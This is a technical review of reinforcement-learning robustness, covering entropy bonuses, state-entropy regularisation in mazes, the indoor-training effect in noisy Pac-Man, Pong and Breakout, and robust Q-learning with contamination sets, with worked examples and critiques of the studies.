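| Entropy weight | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1.0 |
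|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum results are strong evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on sampling actions at test time. Even at the largest entropy bonus weight, the policy is a single fixed rule that keeps the pendulum more upright. The hopper results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 45 percentage points.

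Some of the robust hoppers, however, stand still, which counts as success in the table because a robot that doesn't hop rarely falls over. Without noise, both robots' returns fall as the weight rises. An experimenter who measures suboptimality might therefore prefer a smaller weight than someone who counts failures would, especially if the test noise is mild.

The bonus changes which policy the agent tries to learn, as random moves did for Sarsa, so the gain would count as negative coverage loss. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise against the common practice of reducing the entropy weight during training if robustness matters.

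### How much entropy is enough

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues reduced the entropy weight to zero during training and still found a lasting effect. They used PPO, a policy gradient method, to train agents to control two chaotic systems: the three-variable Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a quantity varying along a line. For each system, they trained ten agents at each of five initial entropy weights. The bonus disappeared after the first quarter of training, so all the agents then optimised the same objective.

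They then added noise to the observations rather than the dynamics. In the Lorenz system, agents that had started with more entropy lost less performance, up to the largest entropy weight. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, the benefit increased up to an intermediate weight and then reversed, most clearly at the largest.

The agents stopped receiving the bonus long before training ended, so they can't have been avoiding states with few safe actions in order to collect it. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that early entropy leads training to smoother policies, whose actions change less when an observation is slightly wrong. The size of the network weights fits this explanation, because it fell with more entropy in the Lorenz system and rose again at the largest bonus weight in the other. This is a correlation over 50 agents per system, and a smoother response to observations may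 not help when the effect of an action changes.

Eysenbach and Levine's theory also gives mixed guidance on the entropy weight. Their bound on the budget for changed dynamics grows with the policy's entropy, so they recommend a larger weight. For changed rewards, however, they find in their appendix that a larger weight shrinks the set of rewards the policy is robust against if the training reward is held fixed. They add that a larger set isn't always desirable, because a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing, like the hopper that stands still. Benefits can also level off with other bonuses, as *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found with state entropy on the pushing task.

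### Tasks that need precise control

An entropy bonus can also stop the agent from learning the task at all. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) demonstrate this in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* with an agent that makes two choices, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. In the bad state, every choice gives −1.

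The best policy is to enter the good state and then aim for the narrow target. The entropy of a uniform choice over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's length, which is log 0.2, or −1.61, for the narrow target and log 2, or 0.69, for the full range. With an entropy weight of 1 and almost no discounting, the good state is therefore worth about 1 − 1.61 = −0.61 and the bad state −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. The agent prefers the bad state, as it would at any entropy weight above about 0.87. More training doesn't help, because the agent is correctly maximising the objective it was given. In the experiment, SAC settled on the wrong half of the range and PPO on the right one.

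Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add states to any problem with continuous actions that leave the truly best policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy objective favour the worst one. Because problems built for a proof may not resemble real ones, the researchers also compared SAC with PPO on simulated robots, with five runs per method. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better on the hopper, a two-link arm and a task where the agent has to get around a wall to reach its goal.

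SAC and PPO differ in much more than the entropy bonus, so this comparison alone can't show that the bonus was the cause. A second experiment is more convincing, in which Zhang and colleagues modified SAC to ignore the bonus in states where it distorted the action values too much. This mostly corrected the behaviour of the vehicle and the quadrotor. They don't propose the modification as a practical method, because measuring the distortion in every state is unrealistic in large problems.

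These robots were tested under the same dynamics they had trained in, so they did not fail for lack of robustness. But their failures do limit how far an experimenter can raise the entropy weight to gain robustness. A quadrotor that needs an exact thrust to stay in the air can't tolerate much randomness at that moment, even if randomness would be harmless a second later. The usual automatic tuning of the weight doesn't solve this because, according to *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), it keeps the policy's entropy close to one preset target in all situations.

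## Action entropy and state entropy in mazes with blocked cells

An action-entropy bonus rewards each random move separately, wherever the agent makes it. The agent can collect most of this bonus by making small random deviations from a single route, but these may not help much if something blocks that route. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues test whether it is better to reward the agent for spreading its visits over many states. They train agents with no bonus, with action entropy or with state entropy, and then block parts of the environment.

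State entropy is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The agent maximises its expected reward plus αH(d), where α is now the weight of the bonus. With S states, H(d) is highest, at log S, when the agent spends the same time in each of them.

### Two corridors

Suppose the start cell opens into two corridors of ten cells each. Both lead to the goal, but the second has a toll that lowers the return by 0.2. The agent takes the second corridor with probability p and then walks straight ahead. Its random choice at the start adds

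h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

to the action entropy of the episode. Without discounting, its state entropy over the 11 steps is

H(d) = log 11 + (10/11) h(p)

Multiplying the state entropy by 11 puts it on the same scale as a sum over steps. The term h(p) then counts ten times, rather than once as in action entropy, because the choice of corridor determines where the agent is for the next ten steps. With a weight of 0.05 per step, the best agent takes the second corridor 1.8% of the time under action entropy and 40% of the time under state entropy.

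If the experimenter blocks the first corridor, these are also roughly the two agents' success rates. An agent that has entered the blocked corridor rarely gets out through random moves. If it steps forward 90% of the time and back 10%, and the block comes after the fifth cell, it needs about 83,000 moves on average to get back to the start. In an open room, by contrast, an agent that steps sideways 10% of the time gets around a single blocked cell after about ten moves.

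The advantage of state entropy in this example depends on sampling actions at test time. If both agents chose actions greedily, they would always take the first corridor and fail. The variety of routes in Eysenbach and Levine's pushing task also depends on sampling.

### Estimating state entropy from nearest neighbours

On a small grid, an experimenter can count visits to get d(s). This doesn't work with continuous states, because the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Ashlag and colleagues instead take a batch of N visited states and measure the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch. Where visits are dense, this distance is small. Up to constants, the entropy estimate is

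(1/N) Σ log ‖x_i − x_i^kNN‖

where x_i^kNN is the k-th nearest neighbour of x_i. *K-Myriad* (2026) applies the same kind of estimate to states pooled from several agents that run in parallel.

To train with this estimate, the agent receives an extra reward at each state,

log( ‖y_i − y_i^kNN‖ + 1 )

where y_i contains the features of the state that the experimenter wants the agent to vary. Suppose k = 3 and the features are the agent's coordinates. A cell that appears four times in the batch earns nothing, because the three nearest neighbours of each visit are at distance zero. A cell that appears once, with its third-nearest neighbour two cells away, earns log 3, or 1.10. The weight of this reward starts high and falls during training to a smaller value above zero.

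### Walls, scattered obstacles and a moved goal

The first tests use MiniGrid, a collection of gridworld tasks. The agent trains on an empty 8×8 grid, starting in the top left corner, with the goal in the bottom right. It can step forward, turn left or turn right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. All three methods use the same policy gradient algorithm, A2C. The state-entropy bonus depends on the agent's position and heading. Ashlag and colleagues train 25 agents per method and run each for 200 episodes in every test.

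| Change at test time | Placement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| one long wall | six cells of a random column, never the first or last | state entropy clearly best |
| scattered obstacles | seven random cells | both bonuses help, action entropy slightly ahead |
| moved goal | any cell except the start | action entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

They plot success rates as curves and don't list scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. Each curve shows the success rate for every possible limit on episode length, so the ranking doesn't depend on one arbitrary step limit.

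A shortest route passes through 13 cells between start and goal. When scattered single-cell obstacles block seven of the 62 available cells, such a route stays clear only about 17% of the time. An agent that always repeats the same moves will therefore usually get stuck, but a little randomness is often enough to get around a single blocked cell.

The long wall covers rows 1 to 6. For the goal to remain reachable, the rows must run from 0 to 7, which leaves a gap at the top and another at the bottom. An agent that goes along the top edge and then down the right side avoids the wall, but one that crosses the grid in a middle row runs into it and may have to move three cells sideways to reach a gap. The result for an agent without a bonus therefore depends partly on which of several similar routes it happened to learn.

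The wall causes a shift loss for an agent that learned a route through the middle, because a policy that is optimal on the empty grid can still lead the agent into the wall. State entropy can reduce this loss by changing the objective so that the agent keeps using more than one route. It also gives the agent more practice in cells away from its main route, which reduces coverage loss. The MiniGrid tests don't separate these two effects, but training an agent without a bonus on the state-entropy agent's experience would help to separate them.

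Moving the goal changes the reward rather than the dynamics. If the new goal is close to the agent's usual route, random actions may be enough to find it. The advantage of state entropy is largest when the new goal is far from the old one.

### The pushing task again

Ashlag and colleagues also repeat Eysenbach and Levine's pushing task with the same barrier. They again train 25 agents per method, this time with PPO, and count an episode as a success if the puck ends within 0.1 of the goal. Agents trained with state entropy do substantially better than those trained with action entropy, which tend to vary their actions around a single route.

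The state-entropy bonus considers only the puck's position, so it rewards the agent for varying what the barrier obstructs. An agent rewarded for varying its arm positions instead might have pushed the puck along the same route every time. All the agents have a recurrent network that gives them a memory of the current episode, so they could change their behaviour when the puck stops, even though their policies are frozen. This memory doesn't favour one method over another, but agents without it might do worse.

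The state-entropy agents in both environments also received some action entropy, because training was unstable without it. To find out which bonus was responsible for the robustness, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both and trained it for another 2 million steps with state entropy alone. Its action entropy fell considerably, but its return and state entropy did not, and it was about as robust to the obstruction as agents trained with both. Action entropy may still have been necessary to find this policy initially.

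### The number of rollouts

In the pushing task, each training batch has 32 rollouts, which are recorded episodes of the current policy. Ashlag and colleagues vary how many rollouts go into each entropy estimate by dividing the batch into groups and looking for nearest neighbours only within a group. They tune the weight of the bonus separately for each group size. With small groups, state entropy can do worse than action entropy. Performance without the barrier hardly changes, so an experimenter who doesn't test under changed dynamics won't notice the problem.

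One of their explanations is that the nearest-neighbour estimate converges slowly in state spaces with many dimensions. With D dimensions, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D) for n rollouts, while errors in estimates of return and action entropy shrink as n^(−1/2). Halving the nearest-neighbour error takes four times as many rollouts with two dimensions and about a thousand times as many with ten. However, the puck's position has only two dimensions, for which the two rates are the same, so a difference in rates can't explain the result in the pushing task.

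Their other explanation fits better. A single rollout through either corridor visits 11 cells, so its entropy is log 11. If the bonus is computed from each rollout separately, the agent gains nothing by alternating between corridors, but it can gain log 2 by taking a winding route through twice as many cells. Such a bonus encourages one long, fixed route instead of several short ones. If the bonus is instead computed over groups of rollouts, an agent that uses both corridors equally receives part of the full bonus for alternating. On average it receives half with groups of two, 78% with groups of four, and 98% with a group of all 32.

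Rollouts may be unnecessary on a small grid with known deterministic dynamics. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) computes policies with high state entropy from eigenvectors and reports exploration competitive with methods that use rollouts. The method maximises entropy alone, so using it here would require adding the task reward.

### Changed rewards

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved for a broad class of bonuses that the policy with the highest reward plus bonus is also optimal for some worst-case reward. Ashlag and colleagues work out which reward changes state entropy protects against. Let Δ(s) be the amount by which an adversary lowers the policy's average reward in state s. The adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

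α log( (1/S) Σ exp( Δ(s)/α ) ) ≤ ε

where ε is its budget. The worst-case expected reward is then exactly

E[r] − α( log S − H(d) ) − ε

The adversary does this by lowering the reward in each state by ε + α log( S d(s) ), so the reward falls most in the states where the agent spends the most time. The two-corridor maze has 21 states before the goal. With α = 1 and ε = 0, an agent that always uses one corridor loses 0.65 reward per step in the worst case, while one that uses both equally loses 0.02.

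With an action-entropy bonus, the adversary's best choice depends only on how likely each action is in the current state. The bonus therefore protects against changes that exploit predictable actions, but not against changes that exploit predictable routes.

The weight α determines how concentrated the changes can be. As α approaches zero, the adversary can't lower the reward in any state by more than ε. As α grows, only the average reduction over all states has to stay within ε, so the adversary can lower the reward in a single state by much more. Moving the goal is a concentrated change, since it removes the reward from one cell and adds it to another. But a larger α also lowers the guaranteed return of any policy that doesn't visit all states equally.

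With either bonus, the set of allowed changes depends on the policy, so two policies don't face exactly the same adversary. The set is the same for every policy only if the bonus is the joint entropy of states and actions, which is the sum of state entropy and average action entropy.

The size of such a set can also be misleading. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards rank all policies in the same order. For example, if two actions lead to the same next state, adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change which is better. In each round of training, they estimate the redundant part of the rewards from the agent's latest episodes and remove it before updating the policy. On a robot arm task where the target moves at test time, their agents keep higher returns than agents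 trained with ordinary action entropy.

### Changed dynamics

For changed dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the return. If P is the training dynamics and P̃ the test dynamics, the bound covers all P̃ for which

α log( (1/S) Σ ( d_P(s) / d_P̃(s) )^(1/α) ) ≤ ε

Here d_P and d_P̃ are the policy's state distributions under the two dynamics. The return under any such P̃ is at least

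exp( E[log r] − α( log S − H(d_P) ) − ε )

The bound doesn't cover the wall test. If the agent visited a cell in training but can't enter it at test time, d_P̃(s) is zero, the ratio is infinite, and no budget is large enough. Most steps in MiniGrid also earn a reward of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the bound guarantees a return of only zero. The evidence that state entropy helps with walls therefore comes from the experiments.

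Adding action entropy at the same weight leaves the set of covered dynamics unchanged but lowers the bound. Ashlag and colleagues don't conclude that action entropy is harmful, because their bound may not be tight and action entropy often helped in their tests.

They also prove that no bonus that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics can make the training objective equal the worst-case return over a set of changed dynamics. If every step earns the same reward, the return is the same under any dynamics, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy. The result applies to both action entropy and state entropy. It doesn't rule out a bonus that leads to a robust policy, since the same policy can be optimal under two objectives that assign it different values.

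Their last negative result concerns rare disasters. Suppose a safe route always returns 1, and a risky one returns 2 in 99% of episodes and −99 in the other 1%, for an average of 0.99. An agent without an entropy bonus takes the safe route. A strong bonus makes the agent take each route about half the time, because their averages are almost equal. Its average return over the worst 1% of episodes is then −49, compared with 1 for the agent without a bonus. Making the disaster worse and the usual reward higher can widen this gap without limit. The result holds for both state and action entropy and does not require the dynamics to change.

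### The cost when nothing changes

Using several routes does not reduce the return if they are equally good. In the two-corridor maze, the state-entropy agent incurs the 0.2 toll in 40% of episodes, so it loses an average of 0.08 per episode while the first corridor is open. The action-entropy agent loses less than 0.004 per episode, but it has almost no protection if the first corridor closes.

Ashlag and colleagues limit this loss in advance by choosing, for each method, the largest weight that lowers performance in the training environment by less than 5%. This makes the comparison fairer, since neither bonus can gain robustness by giving up much more return than the other. The 5% is an upper limit, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

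*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) makes the limit part of the training objective. The agent learns several policies and earns a bonus for making them visit different states, but only when a policy's training return is within a chosen distance of the best. In the corridor example, this distance would have to be at least 0.2 for the agent to keep the second corridor. At test time, the agent tries each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return, so the test isn't zero-shot. If the first corridor is still open, the agent can go back to using it every time, whereas a frozen state-entropy policy continues to lose return in the second corridor.

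## Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout with noise added to the transition table

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the transition dynamics of simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. It reports that an agent trained without the noise often plays the noisy game better than an agent trained with it, so training in the test dynamics isn't always the best choice. The name refers to a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors before playing outside in the wind.

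### Noise in every entry

Bono and colleagues first list every reachable state of a game and write out its transition table. In Pac-Man, the player's piece always goes where the agent sends it. A randomly moving ghost with two open directions takes each with probability 0.5, so two next states have probability 0.5 and all others have probability zero.

For each possible next state s', they draw a number δ(s') from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noisy table is

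P̃(s'|s,a) = ( |S| P(s'|s,a) + δ(s') ) / ( |S| + Σ δ(s') )

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. The division makes the entries for each state and action add up to one. Bono (2022), in *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the master's thesis in which the effect first appeared, explains why the original probabilities need a large multiplier. Without one, the noise would swamp the rules of the game as the number of states grew.

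About half of the δ's are negative, so the formula gives many formerly impossible transitions a negative probability, which the program has to correct somehow. If it sets them to zero, the positive noise adds up to about 0.4σ|S|, and the probability that a step breaks the rules is

q ≈ 0.4σ / (1 + 0.4σ)

This is about 4% at σ = 0.1 ("low noise") and 17% at σ = 0.5 ("high noise"). If the program takes absolute values instead, the figures are 7% and 29%. A step that breaks the rules can put Pac-Man and the ghosts anywhere on the grid.

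Bono and colleagues use σ to measure how far the noisy world is from the original. Because of the multiplier, the same σ moves about the same amount of probability in a large game as in a small one. But σ doesn't measure how much harm the change does. On the cliff, slips at p = 0.1 move 7.5% of the probability, less than the high noise does in these games, yet they lower the return of the edge path from −13 to about −48.

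They also draw new noise before every game, so an agent can't learn where a particular jump leads. Averaged over many games, every state is an equally likely destination, and the noisy world behaves roughly like

P̃(s'|s,a) ≈ (1−q) P(s'|s,a) + q/|S|

The jumps in the second term don't depend on the action. Like the uniform slips in the cliff section, they would leave the ranking of moves in each state unchanged if the values of later states stayed the same. Those values change because a jump may interrupt any plan. The effect is similar to multiplying the discount factor by 0.96 at low noise or 0.83 at high noise, so the agent should give distant rewards somewhat less weight. The chance of a jump at each step is the same on every route, though a shorter game leaves less time for jumps. The best policy for the original game should therefore be close to the best one for the noisy game, and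 the shift loss should be small.

### The games and the agents

Bono and colleagues wrote their own small grid versions of all three games. Pac-Man gets 20 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 200 if a ghost catches him. (The appendix lists 10 points per pellet and a loss of 500 for being caught.) In Pong, the agent gains 500 points if the ball leaves the grid on the opponent's side and loses 500 if it leaves on the agent's side. In Breakout, the agent gets 10 points per brick and 500 for destroying them all, and loses 500 if the ball gets past its paddle.

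The study uses 60 game variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. They differ in layout, noise level and the behaviour of the ghosts or the computer's paddle. The total includes the versions with no added noise, and it is not a count of the variants in which the agent trained without noise did better.

The agents learn by Q-learning or Sarsa and explore with ε-greedy or Boltzmann exploration. Boltzmann exploration chooses action a with probability

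exp( Q(s,a)/τ ) / Σ exp( Q(s,a')/τ )

where τ is the temperature. This is the softmax function again, but applied to value estimates rather than to separately learned preferences. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes it nearly greedy. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *Look Around!*, an earlier version of the study, use τ = 1.5.

In the cell on the edge of the cliff, the four moves have values of −6, −8, −8 and −113. At τ = 1.5, a Boltzmann agent with accurate values goes right 65% of the time, takes each of the two moves worth −8 17% of the time, and practically never steps over the edge. An ε-greedy agent steps over the edge as often as it makes either of the harmless detours. However, Boltzmann exploration doesn't count visits, so it gives no preference to moves the agent has rarely tried. An early run of bad luck can also make the agent avoid a good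 move for a long time.

### The agent trained without noise usually wins

Both agents train for 1,000 episodes. After every ten training episodes, Bono and colleagues test each agent in the noisy world for ten episodes, and they average the results over 500 agents. The two agents may still train for different numbers of steps, since a jump onto a ghost ends a game early.

| Game and layouts | Ghost | Learning and exploration | Higher return in the noisy game |
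|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man v4 | random | Q-learning and Sarsa, each with ε-greedy and Boltzmann | trained without noise |
| Pac-Man v2, v3 and v4 | following, p = 0.3 and 0.6 | Sarsa with ε-greedy | trained without noise |
| Pac-Man v3 | random | Q-learning with Boltzmann | trained without noise |
| Pac-Man v2 | random | not specified | trained with noise |
| Pong p1 and p2 | none | Sarsa with ε-greedy | trained without noise, or level |
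| Breakout b1 and b2 | none | Sarsa with ε-greedy | trained without noise, or level |

In the first two rows, and in Pong and Breakout, the result holds at both σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. Both agents score lower at the higher noise level. Bono and colleagues give p < 0.001 for these comparisons, but with 500 agents even a small difference can reach that level. They plot the returns as learning curves without listing final scores, so it is easier to see which agent scored higher than by how much.

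On Pac-Man v4, the agent trained without noise does better under either exploration rule. The study doesn't test whether Boltzmann exploration makes an agent more robust than ε-greedy, because each comparison is between two agents that explore the same way.

The exception on v2 may depend on the method, because Bono and colleagues list the same maze and ghost among the wins for training without noise when the agents use Sarsa with ε-greedy. In the later version, the agent trained without noise is behind "at the end of training", so it may have led earlier. There must be other exceptions, since the later analysis compares groups of wins and losses in both Pac-Man and Pong.

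Because random jumps make the game strange, Bono and colleagues also changed the opponents' behaviour within the rules of a modified game. The teleporting ghost sometimes jumps to a random cell when it runs into a wall. In a corridor with walls on two sides, it jumps on 25% or 10% of its moves, depending on the setting. On both v2 and v3, agents trained against the random ghost did better than agents trained against the teleporting ghost when both were tested against the teleporting ghost.

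The Pong version gives a similar result by a smaller margin, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In the main text, the agent trains against a random paddle and is tested against one that follows the ball, while the captions reverse the two. The order affects the interpretation because only training against the more predictable opponent fits the tennis analogy.

### Does overlap of visits predict the winner?

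Bono and colleagues explain the wins and losses by comparing which pairs of state and action the two agents tried in training. They divide the pairs into those that both agents tried, those that only the agent trained with noise tried, and those that only the agent trained without noise tried. The sum of the last two shares is

D = P_noise only + P_no noise only

A low D means the agents covered mostly the same pairs. Almost no pairs were exclusive to one agent on Pac-Man v3, where the agent trained without noise won, but a large share were on v2, where it lost.

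Across the Pac-Man variants, D was higher on average where training with noise won, and the same was true for Pong. They also report Spearman correlations, which compare rankings rather than raw values, between D and the lead of the agent trained with noise. These are 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. (The later version defines the lead the other way round but gives the same positive correlations, which would contradict its own group averages. This is probably a misprint.)

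The overlap therefore predicts the winner only weakly. The squared correlations suggest that D accounts for about 18% of the variation in rank in Pac-Man and 7% in Pong. Both D and the lead may depend on the layout or the noise level, so the correlations don't show that different visits caused the result.

D also doesn't distinguish which agent visited the exclusive pairs, and the explanation depends on that. If training with noise helps because the agent visits states that the other never sees, only the first share in the sum should matter. Because D includes the second share, it also rises when the agent trained without noise has more exclusive pairs. In the 2024 version, only the agent trained with noise visits the exclusive pairs on v2, but the 2025 version assigns them to one agent or the other. Correlating each share with the lead separately would be a better test.

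A second problem is that D counts a pair visited once the same as a pair visited a thousand times. With the agents' step size of 0.05, an entry takes 14 visits to move halfway to a fixed target, so two agents that have tried the same pairs can still have very different tables.

Even complete overlap would explain only why training with noise brings no advantage, not why it does harm. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* suggests that an agent may learn the rules of the game more easily without noise.

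### Slower learning under noise

A simple example shows how noise can have this effect. Suppose one move is worth 10 points and another 8, but in the noisy world each has a 4% chance of a jump that makes it worth −100 instead. The first move is still better with noise, with an expected value of 5.6 points against 3.68.

An agent trained without jumps finds the better move after trying each once. An agent trained with them tries each move ten times and picks the one with the higher average result. It has about a 24% chance of picking the wrong move, which happens when more jumps occur during its tries of the better one. As a result, its average return in the noisy world is 5.14, compared with 5.6 for the agent trained without jumps. It would need about 670 tries of each move to reduce the chance of a mistake to 5%.

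The shortfall may not disappear with more training. If the step size stays at 0.05, one jump lowers the better move's entry from 10 to 4.5, and it takes about 20 ordinary tries to get back above 8. With a jump every 25 tries on average, the order of the two entries keeps reversing however long the agent trains. The proof that Q-learning converges requires shrinking step sizes for this reason. The ghosts' random moves have some of this effect even without added noise, and jumps add to it.

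Noise can also increase the number of states the agent has to learn. The state in Pac-Man includes the remaining food. If Pac-Man enters a dead-end corridor with five pellets, he has to eat them in order, so there are six possible arrangements of remaining food. If noise can make him jump into the middle of the corridor, there are 32. The agent trained with noise has to spread the same number of episodes over more states, many of which matter less at test than those on the usual routes.

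In the thesis, Bono trained a DQN agent, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, first on the noisy game and then on the noise-free one. The agent eventually reached its expected performance, but more slowly than one trained without noise from the start. This suggests that early noisy experience can be less useful than the same amount of noise-free experience. It doesn't show how quickly an agent learns to cope with noise, because the experiment measured learning of the noise-free game.

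In another experiment on v3, performance in the noise-free game soon levelled off, but further training without noise kept improving performance in the noisy game. Bono concludes that the agent was still learning things it needed only when the game became harder. As on the windy grid, an agent can play its training game well with a largely unfinished table, so a flat training curve is poor evidence that either agent has converged.

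One result in the thesis casts some doubt on the noise program. Bono reports a large gap between the noise-free game and one with σ = 10⁻¹¹. Under the scaled formula, a jump should occur about once in 250 billion steps at that σ, so no feasible experiment should be able to distinguish the two games. Either the program changed something else when the noise was on, or the noise had more effect than it should at that σ. The later papers add a check at σ = 0, which is the right control for this problem. Such an error needn't favour either agent, since both play the same noisy game at test, but it could have made that game harder to learn.

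Slower learning is therefore a plausible explanation for the indoor-training effect, though Bono and colleagues haven't isolated it. A direct test would give both agents many more episodes with shrinking step sizes. If the agent trained with noise caught up, the effect would be due to limited training time. A second run with a fixed step size would show how much of the remaining gap comes from fluctuations in the learned values.

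We also shouldn't expect the effect with every kind of noise. In the cliff task, a Q-learner that trains with slips and records the moves it chose can learn the safer route. The gain of 25 points or more may well outweigh slower learning.

### Training on the test dynamics as a yardstick

Bono and colleagues consider an agent to generalise well if it does as well in the noisy world as an agent trained there. The agent trained there may not have the best possible policy, however. In the two-move example, the agent trained without jumps has a suboptimality of −0.46 relative to the agent trained with jumps for ten tries per move. Measured against the best policy for the noisy world, the agent trained without jumps has a suboptimality of zero, and the agent trained with jumps has a suboptimality of 0.46.

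The return of an agent trained on the test dynamics for a finite time is not an upper bound on test return, because it also depends on the agent's training budget, step size and exploration. If that agent has learned badly, another agent can match its return and still miss most of the return available. Normalized scores that use a trained expert as the 100% mark have the same problem.

Bono and colleagues had the full transition table, so on the smaller layouts they could have calculated the best policy by value iteration and used its return as a better reference. The noise makes every state a possible successor of every other, which would normally make value iteration slow. But since the noise changes before each game, a good approximation needs only the average value over all destinations of a jump, calculated once per sweep for each arrangement of the food. Where even this is too slow,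 the highest return that any tested policy achieves in the noisy world is a safer benchmark than the return of the agent trained there, because it can't be lower, though it may still be below the optimum.

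## Q-learning that trains against the worst dynamics in a set

An agent can also train without disturbances and account for them when it computes its values, as the adversarial rules on the cliff do for slips. The general framework for this, the robust Markov decision process, addresses shift loss directly. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which contains the transition dynamics that might apply at test time, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them.

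Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gives each pair of state and action its own set of possible next-state distributions. If an imagined adversary can choose from each set independently, a condition called rectangularity, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min Σ P̃(s'|s,a) V(s')

Here V(s') is the highest Q-table entry for s', and the minimum runs over the distributions P̃ in the set for (s,a). *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) describes a method for solving this equation with the same worst-case computational complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

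A simple choice is the contamination set. With probability 1−ρ the training dynamics apply, and with probability ρ the adversary picks the next state. It always picks the state with the lowest value, so the equation becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ [ (1−ρ) Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') + ρ min V ]

where min V is the lowest value of any state.

### Two sets for the two routes

In the earlier example, route A takes two steps, route B takes four, and a fall into the pit gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. If the adversary can send the agent into the pit on any step, with ρ = 0.1 and no discounting, the last step of A is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7, and the whole route is worth 0.9 × (−0.04 + 1.7) + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.394. Route B is worth only 0.871 because the adversary has four chances instead of two. If only the first step of A can fail, A is worth 1.664 and B, which cannot fail, is worth 1.88.

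| ρ | A, any step can fail | B, any step can fail | A, only its first step can fail | B, only A's first step can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.960 | 1.880 | 1.960 | 1.880 |
| 0.01 | 1.901 | 1.764 | 1.930 | 1.880 |
| 0.1 | 1.394 | 0.871 | 1.664 | 1.880 |
| 0.4 | 0.056 | −0.658 | 0.776 | 1.880 |

At ρ = 0.1, the robust route is A for one set and B for the other, so which policy counts as robust depends on the choice of set as well as the size of the disturbance.

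### Why the contamination set favours short routes

The term ρ min V is the same for every move in every cell, so it can't change which move ranks highest. Only the factor 1−ρ on later values can. In a task that never ends, the robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for the training dynamics, with the discount factor γ(1−ρ) in place of γ. The random jumps in Pac-Man had almost the same effect, since they add an average over all states instead of the minimum that the contamination set adds.

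If episodes can end, the constant also penalizes each further step when min V is negative, which pushes the agent to finish sooner. This can make a robust agent less careful. Suppose the first step of A already fails with probability 0.1 in training. An ordinary agent learns this and takes B, which it values at 1.88, over A at 1.664. A robust agent that also allows for a fall on any step, with ρ = 0.1, values A at 1.155 and B at 0.871, so it takes A, the route past the only pit that exists.

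In the cliff-walking task, the contamination set gives no protection. It adds the same penalty to every step, so the shortest route stays the best for any ρ below 1, and the agent walks along the edge and falls as often as a Q-learner. Restricting the adversary to cells that a slip could reach fixes this by making the edge more dangerous than the top row. The edge also becomes more dangerous under the rule of Klima and colleagues, where the adversary picks among the agent's moves.

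### Robust Q-learning on FrozenLake

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, turn the equation for contamination sets into a Q-learning rule. They write it in costs. In rewards it is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ(1−ρ) V(s') + γρ min V − Q(s,a) ]

The agent needs only the lowest value in its own table, without a model of the dynamics or simulated disturbances. In the earlier Q-learning example, the best entry in the next cell was 1.50, γ was 0.9, and the ordinary target was 1.31. If the worst cell has a value of −1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust target is 1.085.

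Wang and Zou test the rule on FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent has to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. During training, each move has probability p of sending the agent to a uniformly random cell. The test has no such jumps, which reverses the order of the wind test. They plot the returns of 30 runs for several values of p and ρ but don't list scores. Overall, robust Q-learning gets much higher returns than ordinary Q-learning, and the gap grows as p and ρ increase.

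One reason to doubt that guarding against the worst case produced this lead is that the test environment is outside the uncertainty set. The set is centred on the noisy training dynamics, and every member keeps at least a share 1−ρ of the random jumps, so no set with ρ below 1 includes an environment without them. The convergence theorem therefore gives no guarantee about this test.

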